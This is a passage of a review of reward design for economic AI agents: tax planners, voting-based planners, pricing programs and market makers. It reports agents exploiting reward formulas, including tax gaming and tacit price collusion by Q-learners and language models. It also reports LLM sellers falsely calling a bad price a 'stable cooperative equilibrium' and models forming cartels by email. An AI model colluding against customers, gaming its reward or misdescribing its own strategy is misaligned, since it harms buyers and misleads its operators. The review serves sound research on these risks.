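The ranking of the older tax systems depended on the score. The Saez taxes always beat the US taxes on the inverse-income average, but the US taxes often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The trained tax schedules were similar under the two objectives with four workers but diverged with ten, where overall rates were lower under equality times productivity.

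In the four-worker schedule, rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, so the tax was neither progressive (rates rising with income) nor regressive (rates falling with income). Transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46 per cent larger than under the other systems, and the least skilled earned 9 per cent more from trading. Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for the schedules, though repeated training runs in the same world produced similar ones.

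The workers divided the labour among themselves. Those with little building skill gathered and sold wood and stone, and the most skilled bought these materials and built houses. No rule assigned these roles. Some workers earned three times as much per house as others, and this difference, together with rewards based on coins and labour, was enough to produce the specialisation. This makes the simulation more convincing as a model of an economy, but it is weak evidence for any particular tax, since many different rewards and simulated worlds would also produce specialists.

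### How far the gains carry over

In the most direct test of realism, in the 2020 version, participants recruited online played the game for real money under a tax schedule that the planner had learned from simulated workers. The schedule achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez taxes, and a higher inverse-income average. That the taxes worked on people without further adjustment is impressive. But the 16 per cent advantage in the planner's main score largely disappeared, which suggests that it depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

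Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to real economies. Their simulated workers are few and rational, cannot hide income and do not represent any actual population. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by David Parkes of the AI Economist team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) add that few governments would consider the original plan. They describe it as taxing all incomes at marginal rates above 50 per cent and lower incomes at up to 80 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the four-worker schedule as neither progressive nor regressive, but either version would be difficult to defend to voters.

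Other researchers have so far mostly extended the system rather than independently checking its results. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, added votes on resources and a market in houses, then built a similar world with language models as the workers. With trained workers, building was most common relative to trading under a mixed system in which the planner carried out the workers' votes. With language models, building seemed to peak under the most collective system if the model running the game prioritised equality, and under the most individualistic one if it prioritised productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory, but the disagreement between the two kinds of worker is a reason to doubt conclusions based on only one.

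### Moving income between tax years

The high earners in the grid world learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose, for example, that the rate is 60 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent on anything above. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 60 each year, or 120 in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 60 on the first 100 and 20 on the second, or 80 in total. A builder could do this by storing materials in one year and building houses in the next.

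The trick only works when tax rates fall as income rises. If the rate is instead 20 per cent on the first 100 coins and 60 per cent above that, the steady worker pays 40 over the two years and the irregular one pays 80. As expected, Zheng and colleagues did not observe the behaviour under the progressive US schedule. They call the behaviour tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, which is impossible in their simulator because the planner sees all income.

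The trained planner lost more revenue to gaming as gaming increased, but its net revenue was still the highest of any system. It could have chosen progressive rates, which would have removed the advantage of irregular earnings, but the schedule it learned kept some of that advantage and still scored better. An economist studying how people respond to taxes would count the loophole as a finding, but a government that adopted the schedule would have to explain to someone with a steady wage why a neighbour with the same earnings over two years had paid a third less tax. Neither of the planner's two rewards accounts for that kind of fairness.

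*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a larger economy, with up to 10,000 households, a firm, a bank and a government, and is set up with real economic data. Households choose how much to work and save, and the government taxes income, wealth and consumption. Here too, households trained to maximise their utility learned to avoid taxes, and rich and poor households adopted different strategies for working and saving. Two quite different simulators have now produced some form of tax avoidance, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the grid world.

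### Rewarding growth or household welfare

TaxAI lets the designer choose among four objectives for the government, namely economic growth, equality, social welfare and a combination of these. The growth reward at each step is

(Y(t) − Y(t−1)) / Y(t−1),

where Y is the economy's output, and the government maximises the discounted sum. Output depends on labour and on capital, which comes from savings. Longer hours therefore raise output, and the reward ignores whatever the hours cost the households.

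The formula also rewards instability. If output falls from 100 to 50 and then recovers to 100, growth is −50 per cent in one step and +100 per cent in the next, which adds up to +50, while an economy that stays at 100 scores 0. Discounting reduces this bonus but does not remove it. A real government could hardly engineer such a swing, and a simulated one may also find it difficult because capital builds up slowly. A designer could avoid the problem by summing changes in the logarithm of output, which cancel when output returns to its starting point.

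Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, used an economy based on TaxAI but gave the government the sum of the households' own rewards. Each household receives

log c − h^(1+ζ) / (1 + ζ),

where c is its consumption, h is its hours of work and ζ (zeta) sets how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. Compared with an economy without taxes, the trained government raised social welfare significantly. Households worked less, earned higher wages and consumed more, and they saved a smaller share of their income. Evans and colleagues link the extra consumption to higher taxes on wealth. Wealth also became more equal, although the government received no reward for equality.

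An example with invented numbers shows how such a change would affect the reward of a planner that targets growth. Let ζ be 1, and let a household cut its hours from 0.6 to 0.4 of the maximum. The saving in effort is worth 0.10, so the household is better off as long as its consumption falls by less than 9.5 per cent. If every household does the same and the amount of capital stays fixed, output falls by about 24 per cent. Consumption can fall by less than output for a time if people save less. If it falls by less than 9.5 per cent, a welfare planner's reward rises even though a growth planner's reward drops as it would in a deep recession.

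Wages are higher partly because the simulator sets the hourly wage from the ratio of capital to labour. The wage therefore rises when people work less, provided that capital does not shrink as quickly. This helps households that live on wages more than those that live on savings, and may explain some of the improvement in equality.

The fall in saving is harder to judge. TaxAI sums a household's rewards only up to a final step, so capital left over after that step adds nothing to the total. If the ADAGE economy works the same way, some of the gain could come from consuming savings that would have been needed in a longer simulation. Running the learned taxes over a longer period would settle the question. Evans and colleagues also compared their government only with an economy that had no taxes, so the result shows that the planner can improve its score, but not that its taxes are better than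 those an economist would suggest.

Working less is a success by the standard that Evans and colleagues chose, which seems reasonable because people value their free time. Shorter hours would not in themselves raise the AI Economist's product, which would fall if they led to lower incomes among the poorer workers.

### Language models as taxpayers and planner

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the workers and the planner with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 100 workers has an invented biography and a skill level drawn from US census data, and chooses how many hours to work each week. The planner reads summaries of incomes and welfare, along with the best tax schedule so far and its score, and proposes changes. The models are not trained during the simulation, so the score affects the planner only as a number in its prompt.

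The planner's performance depended heavily on the instructions that accompanied its score. Karten and colleagues told it to try a variety of taxes and then settle on the best ones. With both instructions, it reached 84.9 per cent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 77.9 per cent without the instruction to explore and 63.0 per cent without the instruction to settle. The workers also needed time to adapt. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, welfare reached 62 per cent of the best attainable, compared with 90 per cent when each tax year lasted 128 steps.

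The Saez taxes raised welfare more than the planner did, although according to the abstract the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions. In the version with the seven US tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93 per cent over actual US rates, while a Saez schedule, which Karten and colleagues found by searching around the planner's solution, raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez taxes also did better in a simpler version with three brackets. It is still interesting that a language model came this close without any training.

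The size of those percentages depends on an unusual welfare function. Karten and colleagues weight each worker's utility by 1/z, where z is income before tax, and add up the results. Zheng and colleagues had scaled their similar weights to sum to 1, and without that step the score can fall as workers become richer. With η at 0.23, as in the AI Economist, and before any deduction for labour, a worker who earns and keeps 40 coins adds 0.52 to the score, while one who earns and keeps 80 adds only 0.46. A worker who earns 1 coin and ends up with 40 after rebates adds 20.9. Taken literally, the formula rewards a planner for getting workers to earn almost nothing and live on transfers. The planner does not seem to have reached this outcome, since incomes before tax stayed stable while incomes after tax became more equal, but a more thorough search might find it.

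In the seven-bracket version, welfare also includes each worker's opinion of the tax system. The language model judges whether a worker with a given biography would be satisfied, and a dissatisfied worker loses utility. One biography describes an entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. Playing an entrepreneur, the model rated one tax schedule satisfactory because the entrepreneur would keep at least 65 per cent of the next dollar earned and pay less than 25 per cent overall. The planner can therefore raise its reward by pleasing these simulated workers. There is reason to count people's views about taxes, but these are a language model's guesses at what entrepreneurs or teachers think, and nobody in either profession has confirmed them.

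Karten and colleagues then let the workers elect the planner, who sets the taxes, by majority vote each year. In a run with three workers, nothing stopped the majority from using the taxes for itself. Two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and kept their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about a quarter lower. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner's tax schedule was good and drifted when it was poor.

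### Votes as the reward

In a 2022 study known as Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to win votes from people. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the experiment in their review. Four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor, and the planner decides how to share it. In the harder version, one player starts each round with 10 coins and the other three with fewer, in some games only 2. People played under two different sharing rules and voted for the one they preferred.

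Suppose the three poorer players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, and the fund grows by half. The table shows the players' final coins under three ways of sharing the fund.

| Sharing rule | Rich player, if it contributes everything | Rich player, if it contributes nothing | Each poorer player, if everyone contributes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.25 | 14.5 | 8.25 |
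| In proportion to coins contributed | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 8.25 | 10 | 8.25 |

Under equal sharing, the rich player loses 6.25 coins by contributing everything. If it contributes nothing, each poorer player ends up with only 4.5, so the rule is less generous to them than it looks. Sharing in proportion to coins gives everyone a reason to contribute, but the rich player gains 5 coins and each of the others only 2. Under the last rule, the rich player loses only 1.75 coins by contributing, and the poorer players do well.

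The trained planner's policy was close to this last rule, with an added penalty. It returned little or nothing to players who contributed a small fraction of their coins, which gave them a reason to put in at least half. It won more votes than the rules the researchers designed, and more than people who took the planner's role. The review also describes an earlier planner trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other. That planner began by rewarding cooperation and switched to punishing betrayal once cooperation became so common that rewarding it was expensive.

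The players' freedom to withhold their coins probably kept the planner from taking everything it could from the one rich player, even though it needed only a majority and the other three voters were poorer. If the rich player stops contributing, the majority gets less, so a policy that causes this also loses votes. This protects a minority only if it can withhold something that the majority needs.

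Votes have an advantage over the welfare functions because the researchers did not have to decide how much equality is worth in coins. They still influenced the answer by choosing to recruit voters through a crowdsourcing website, ask them to compare two games they had just played, and count a simple majority. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that majority voting may override minorities with legitimate views, and that votes alone leave out the deliberation and institutions of real democracies.

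The planner also never trained directly on people, since it needed far more games than people could play. Koster and colleagues collected games played under simple sharing rules, trained neural networks to imitate the players and their votes, and trained the planner to win the imitators' votes. They then tested it on new people. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the imitators had learned from people playing under rules other than the planner's. The learned policy did carry over to people, which is better evidence than any of the tax simulations offers, apart from the AI Economist's human trial.

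A later method, HCMD-zero, reduces the problem by repeating the cycle. It starts with a random sharing rule, collects votes from people, trains imitators and a new rule, and tries that rule on new people. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by researchers. Repetition does not protect against players who vote strategically because they know their votes will train the planner. Researchers also still have to choose who votes before training starts.

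## Pricing agents rewarded for their own profit

A tax planner's reward depends on how a whole population fares, while a pricing program is normally rewarded only for the profit of the firm that runs it. In the opening example of two sellers, both did better by holding a price of 6 than by undercutting, as long as each expected the other to respond to a cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at tacit collusion on their own, and much of the later research reuses its market.

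### Two firms and fifteen prices

Two firms each sell one product that costs 1 per unit to make, and both set a price at the same moment in every period. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing. Under logit demand, a standard model of such choices, firm i's share of the buyers is

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 2 stands for the quality of the products and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products seem to buyers; with a smaller number, more buyers would switch over a small price difference. Each firm's only reward is its profit in the current period, (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

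In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47 and each firm earns 0.223. An owner of both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each. But if both firms charged that price, either could earn 0.41 for one round by cutting its price to 1.66, which would reduce the other's profit to 0.20. The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that includes both the equilibrium price and the joint owner's price.

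The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each program remembers the two prices of the previous period, which makes 225 possible situations, and keeps a table with one cell for every combination of situation and price, 3,375 in all. The number Q in a cell estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

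new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.95. Suppose α is 0.15, the cell contains 5, the firm has just earned 0.30, and the best price in the next situation has a Q of 6. The term in brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the cell moves from 5 to 5.15.

At first the programs choose prices at random, and over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest Q. In the main experiment, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. The programs start with no knowledge of demand and can communicate only through their prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and ended a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

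### Profit gain

To compare results across markets, they measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level to the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each firm earns 0.320 on average, the profit gain is (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114, or about 85 per cent, which was the average in the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent.

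| Version of the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

Part of the drop with more firms comes from poorer learning, because the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms. When the programs explored more, the gain for three firms rose to nearly 75 per cent. The result in the last row is close to competition, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would alone give a gain of about 12 per cent.

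### A forced price cut

High prices do not prove collusion, because a program may not have learned that cutting its price would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until both programs had settled on their strategies, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program kept to its learned strategy, and after that period the first program returned to its own learned strategy.

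If both programs had settled at 1.78 and one then cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 per cent in the next period, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut had been large or small. The program that had made the cut charged slightly more than the rival in that period. Both then raised their prices to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and a firm that started from 1.78 lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

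After a small cut, both prices fell further before recovering. Punishment would produce this pattern, but a system that simply drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profit. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's. Over all sessions, the programs lost only about 0.2 per cent of their profit by not responding optimally.

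### Years of learning

The programs needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. A session of 850,000 periods, the average for settings in the middle of the range, would take about eight years if each program chose a price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. But when they paired each trained program with a new partner, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time.

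Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning algorithm in the same kind of market. The algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months if each period lasts five minutes. In 36 per cent of the simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut would have raised profit, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent. Slow learning is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2020, though six months of trial and error in a real shop would still be expensive.

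### Failed exploration and the learning rule

A more fundamental objection is that the programs charge high prices because they have explored too little. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites work in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not collude at all. The review also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that high prices set by algorithms should not be conflated with collusion.

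Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, kept profit as the reward and changed only how the programs learned from it. Two firms sell identical goods that cost them 2 each, and buyers pay up to 10 and go to the cheaper firm. The programs count only current-period profit, so punishment plays no part. In asynchronous learning, a program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. In synchronous learning, it also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Synchronous learners quickly settled just above cost, while asynchronous learners settled far above it, in some cases close to the monopoly price of 10.

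Suppose an asynchronous learner once tried a price of 7.90 while its rival charged 5. It sold nothing, so its estimate of the profit from charging 7.90 fell. Later both firms charge 8, each sells to half the market, and each earns 3. A cut to 7.90 would now earn 5.90, but the learner's estimate still reflects the earlier failure, so it stays at 8. A synchronous learner uses the rival's current price of 8 to calculate that 7.90 would have earned 5.90, and cuts its price.

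When the programs also valued future profits, synchronous learners raised prices above the competitive level, but significantly less than asynchronous learners did. Asker and colleagues compared these results with those of programs that could not react to past prices, and concluded that punishment explained only part of the high prices. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that prices were nearly competitive when programs had no memory. The difference may arise because Asker and colleagues' basic market has identical products and starts without random exploration.

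The two studies suggest that punishment strategies and mistakes can both keep prices high, and that the balance between them depends on the algorithm. Knowing that agents are rewarded for profit is therefore not enough to predict the price. Asker and colleagues expect real pricing programs to fall somewhere between their two extremes, since even a simple shopkeeper can infer something about demand at prices they haven't tried.

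Evidence from actual markets is limited, but it is consistent with the simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose in areas with two competitors after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Such data cannot show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

### Traders who hold back

Financial markets are a natural place to look for the same behaviour because traders can interact millions of times in days. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know something about an asset's true value and are rewarded for trading profit. According to Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, the speculators are Q-learners in a repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. In this kind of game,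 large orders move the price against the trader, so the speculators earn more as a group if each trades cautiously.

The speculators learned to collude without any agreement or communication, and earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms. When many investors pay little attention to the information in prices and random trading adds little risk, the speculators use price-trigger strategies, in which an unusual price movement sets off a period of aggressive trading. In other conditions, the collusion comes from over-pruning bias, in which the learners discard strategies too readily after bad results. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues warn that prices can then carry less information and that it can become harder to trade without moving the price. They attribute these effects to both "artificial intelligence and stupidity".

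The columnist Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word makes no sense where there is no agreement or intent. Economists have long called this case tacit collusion, but Brown's objection has some force when applied to over-pruning. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, and by that standard a trader who has wrongly given up on a good strategy is not colluding. Other investors lose whether or not this counts as collusion, because speculators who hold back reveal less of what they know, which makes prices a poorer guide to what the asset is worth.

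### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of models in the market used by Calvano and colleagues and instructed them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. In each period, a model received the recent prices, its own results and the notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not mention collusion or retaliation, or say that the competitor was a computer. Prices soon rose well above the competitive level. The main runs lasted 300 periods, a tiny fraction of the number Q-learning needs.

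Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first prompt led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. Both prompts stated the same goal, so an operator who added the sentence about quantity as harmless business advice would have lowered prices without meaning to.

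The models that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced a model's notes with passages about avoiding price wars from other runs, and let the run continue. This raised prices substantially, while passages about undercutting lowered them. This is better evidence than a model's own explanation, which may not describe what produced its choice. The paper has been revised several times since January 2024, and the August 2026 version reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

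Competing shops may use models from different companies. Lee put four sellers in an enlarged version of the market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table shows averages over the last 50 periods. Consumer surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay, scaled to be 0 under monopoly and 1 under competition.

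| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The four GPT sellers charged the highest average price in the table but had the lowest profit gain, which on its own would suggest that they competed hardest. Their prices had risen so far above the monopoly level that most buyers left, which hurt the sellers as well. Profit gain measures collusion only while prices stay between the competitive and monopoly levels, so Lee also reports prices and consumer surplus.

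Gemini always opened at 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, the market settled at that price. Each seller then earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 on its own would have earned about 14 times as much in that round. The models wrote in their notes that the 3.00 price was a stable cooperative equilibrium from which nobody had a reason to deviate. The models in Agent Bazaar that praised price floors as stability made a similar claim. In the Gemini runs the claim was plainly false, because the price was bad for both buyers and sellers.

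The sellers in Lee's markets also did little to punish undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini answered only 22 per cent of new undercuts with a price cut of its own, and Claude 18 per cent. Fish and colleagues had found a pattern consistent with reward and punishment, in which a low price led the competitor to charge less for several periods. In Lee's experiment, prices seem to have stayed high largely because the models stopped reacting. A seller that pursued profit more aggressively could have exploited this, and DeepSeek did so to some extent. When paired with Gemini, it charged 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85, which gave it a profit advantage equal to about 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

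A regulator looking for the firm that pushed the price up would therefore identify Gemini, which earned less than the other firm when paired with Claude or DeepSeek.

Researchers disagree about whether a mix of models protects buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Tsoukalas, 2026) concludes that collusion among identical language models is fragile once sellers differ as they typically do in real deployments. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets, where the average profit gains were 31 and 40 per cent respectively, but the market with one model from each company was much more competitive. None of Lee's results for particular mixes stayed significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the experiment used a single prompt and only the cheapest models. It does show that testing a model against copies of itself is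 a poor guide to what happens when it competes with other models.

### Whose goal profit serves

Profit is close to being a firm's intended goal, so a designer who rewards a pricing program for profit may have made no mistake. The Q-learning programs that held their prices near the monopoly level delivered that profit. Profit is a proxy only when the goal is a market that works well for everyone, as it is for a regulator or the operator of an online marketplace.

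The cost to buyers in the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues can be computed with the consumer surplus formula that Lee uses. If both firms move from the competitive to the monopoly price, buyers lose 0.388 per period and the firms together gain 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is lost because the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 27 per cent. Total gains from trade fall by about 14 per cent, even though both programs' rewards rise.

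Tacit collusion differs from the case of the tax planners that scored well on a badly chosen welfare formula, because a firm that fully understood its program's strategy might be delighted with it. A better measure of profit would not help buyers, and could hurt them if it made the programs more patient. The conflict is between the firm and its customers, and it existed long before automated pricing. Undercutting normally keeps prices down, and tacit collusion weakens that pressure without changing the reward.

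In some cases the firm would object too. The four Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 and the drifting GPT sellers had the right instruction but followed it badly. A firm also has goals that its program's profit figure may leave out, such as staying within the law. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so a firm whose program has learned to punish price cuts may have broken no rule, but the law traditionally forbids cartels like those that language models agreed by email in Vending-Bench. Firms cannot count on tolerance in either case. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026, in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

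### What lowers prices

The simplest change to the objective is to give future profits less weight. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 in their experiments, the profit gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. Few firms would make this change voluntarily because their profits would be much lower, and a regulator would have to inspect the code to enforce it.

Changing the learning rule may be easier to reconcile with a firm's interests. Asker and colleagues programmed asynchronous learners to assume that demand does not rise when the price does. A firm that sells nothing at 7 can then infer that it would also have sold nothing at 8, and lower its estimates for all higher prices at once. This reduced prices far more than random experimentation did, and took less computation. Each firm has its own reason to want this knowledge, because it helps the firm notice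 when a price cut would be profitable.

A stricter safeguard is to have programs avoid dominated prices, meaning prices that earn less in a single round than some other price, whatever the rival does. In the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, the best response to the highest available price, 1.97, is about 1.68, so anything above 1.68 is dominated. Once both firms rule out those prices, anything above about 1.56, the best response to 1.68, is dominated too, and repeating this step lowers the limit towards 1.47. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) studies learners of this kind in the same type of market and reaches the conclusion in its title. Such programs cannot learn to hold a price of 1.78 because they judge each price by a single round. As with a low discount factor, firms would give up profits they could have earned together.

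Marketplace operators can limit collusion without changing the sellers' programs. Asker and colleagues describe simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest in which a platform designed its marketplace to limit collusion among Q-learning sellers. Consumer surplus rose, and the platform could also benefit, which gives it a reason to adopt such rules. The choice of rules probably matters a great deal. For example, showing buyers only the cheapest offer would make undercutting more tempting but also make punishment harsher. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain was still above 77 per cent even when products were perfect substitutes, so that the cheapest seller took every buyer.

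Telling language models not to collude seems to be a weak safeguard. Lee reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models chose how much to produce. A ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Another wording might work better, since Fish and colleagues showed that prompts affect prices. An operator would still have to check the resulting prices rather than rely on the instruction.

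Competition authorities could also obtain a firm's pricing program, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, and run it in a simulated copy of its market, where they could force a price cut and watch for punishment. In the researchers' own experiment, the profit gain dropped to about 20 per cent when trained programs were paired with new partners, so an authority that tested a program without its actual competitors' programs could easily miss collusion.

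## Trading agents: inventory penalties, market share and learned spoofing

A pricing program in a shop profits by selling goods for more than they cost, but a trading program can profit by serving other traders, by guessing which way prices will move, or by moving prices itself. A reward based only on profit doesn't distinguish between these, so researchers who want only one kind of trading have had to rewrite the reward.

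### The order book and the market maker

Most shares trade through a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price. Each offer, called a limit order, waits in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. If the highest offer to buy is at 100.00 and the lowest offer to sell is at 100.50, the spread is the gap between them, 0.50, and the mid-price is their average, 100.25.

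A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, so that others can trade at any moment, and earns the gap between its two prices. If it offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and to sell 100 at 101.00, and other traders accept both offers, it makes 150. If they accept only the offer to buy, it holds an inventory of 100 shares, which lose value if the price falls. A market maker that has sold more than it bought has a negative inventory and loses money if the price rises.

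### Damping the gains from held stock

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained market makers on eight months of records from 2010 for ten European shares. Their simulator replays the historical order book and lets the agent add its own orders. The obvious reward is the change in the agent's wealth:

profit = shares sold × (selling price − mid-price) + shares bought × (mid-price − buying price) + inventory × change in mid-price.

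Suppose the agent sells 100 shares at 0.75 above the mid-price and still holds 1,000. The sale earns 75. If the mid-price then rises by 0.25, the held shares gain 250 and the reward is 325. If it falls by 0.25, they lose 250 and the reward is −175. The inventory term is much larger than the income from trading, so an agent with this reward may focus on betting on price movements.

Spooner and colleagues tried two ways of damping this term. Symmetric damping removes a fraction η of both gains and losses on inventory:

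reward = profit − η × inventory × change in mid-price.

With η at 0.6, the agent in the example receives 325 − 150 = 175 after the rise and −175 + 150 = −25 after the fall. Asymmetric damping reduces only the gains:

reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × change in mid-price).

The agent again receives 175 after the rise, but the full −175 after the fall.

| Reward | Price rises by 0.25 | Price falls by 0.25 | Average if both are equally likely |
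|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 325 | −175 | 75 |
| Symmetric damping | 175 | −25 | 75 |
| Asymmetric damping | 175 | −175 | 0 |

Only asymmetric damping lowers the average reward for holding shares when the price has no trend. Under plain profit, a bet on the direction of the price earns a positive average reward if it is right more than half the time. Symmetric damping shrinks gains and losses by the same proportion, so that threshold stays the same. Under asymmetric damping, the bet has to be right more than 1/(2 − η) of the time, or 71 per cent when η is 0.6.

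The next table gives the average and standard deviation of daily profit for three of the shares on days the agents had not trained on. Spooner and colleagues divided profit by the average spread to make the shares comparable. The figures are in units of 10,000.

| Share | Profit | Symmetric damping | Asymmetric damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | −11.80 ± 214.15 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
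| Vodafone | 6.65 ± 37.26 | 8.87 ± 93.14 | 9.63 ± 6.94 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 27.38 ± 155.93 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |

Spooner and colleagues conclude that symmetric damping made the basic agent's flaws worse. It increased the variation for nine of the ten shares, though it also raised average profit for nine. Asymmetric damping reduced the variation for all ten, while average profit rose for five and fell for five, so its clear benefit is steadier income. Santander's average of 39.59 under plain profit could easily be luck, given such large swings over only 40 test days, so the large apparent loss from asymmetric damping there may not be real.

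For HSBC, the agent began to switch from large, one-sided inventories to small ones when η was only about 0.1. At that level, a bet needs to be right just 53 per cent of the time, so the agent's predictions of price movements were probably little better than guesses. Damping also made training more stable.

The final agent combined asymmetric damping with a better representation of market conditions. Its average position was between 1 and 229 shares, depending on the stock, although it was allowed to hold up to 10,000. It made money on seven of the ten stocks, broke even on one and lost money on two.

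Later researchers agree that plain profit is a poor reward for a market maker, but disagree on what should replace it. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several rewards over 150 trading sessions and finds that asymmetric damping was the second most profitable but controlled inventory poorly. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) keeps the damping and adds a bonus for trading at good prices and a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

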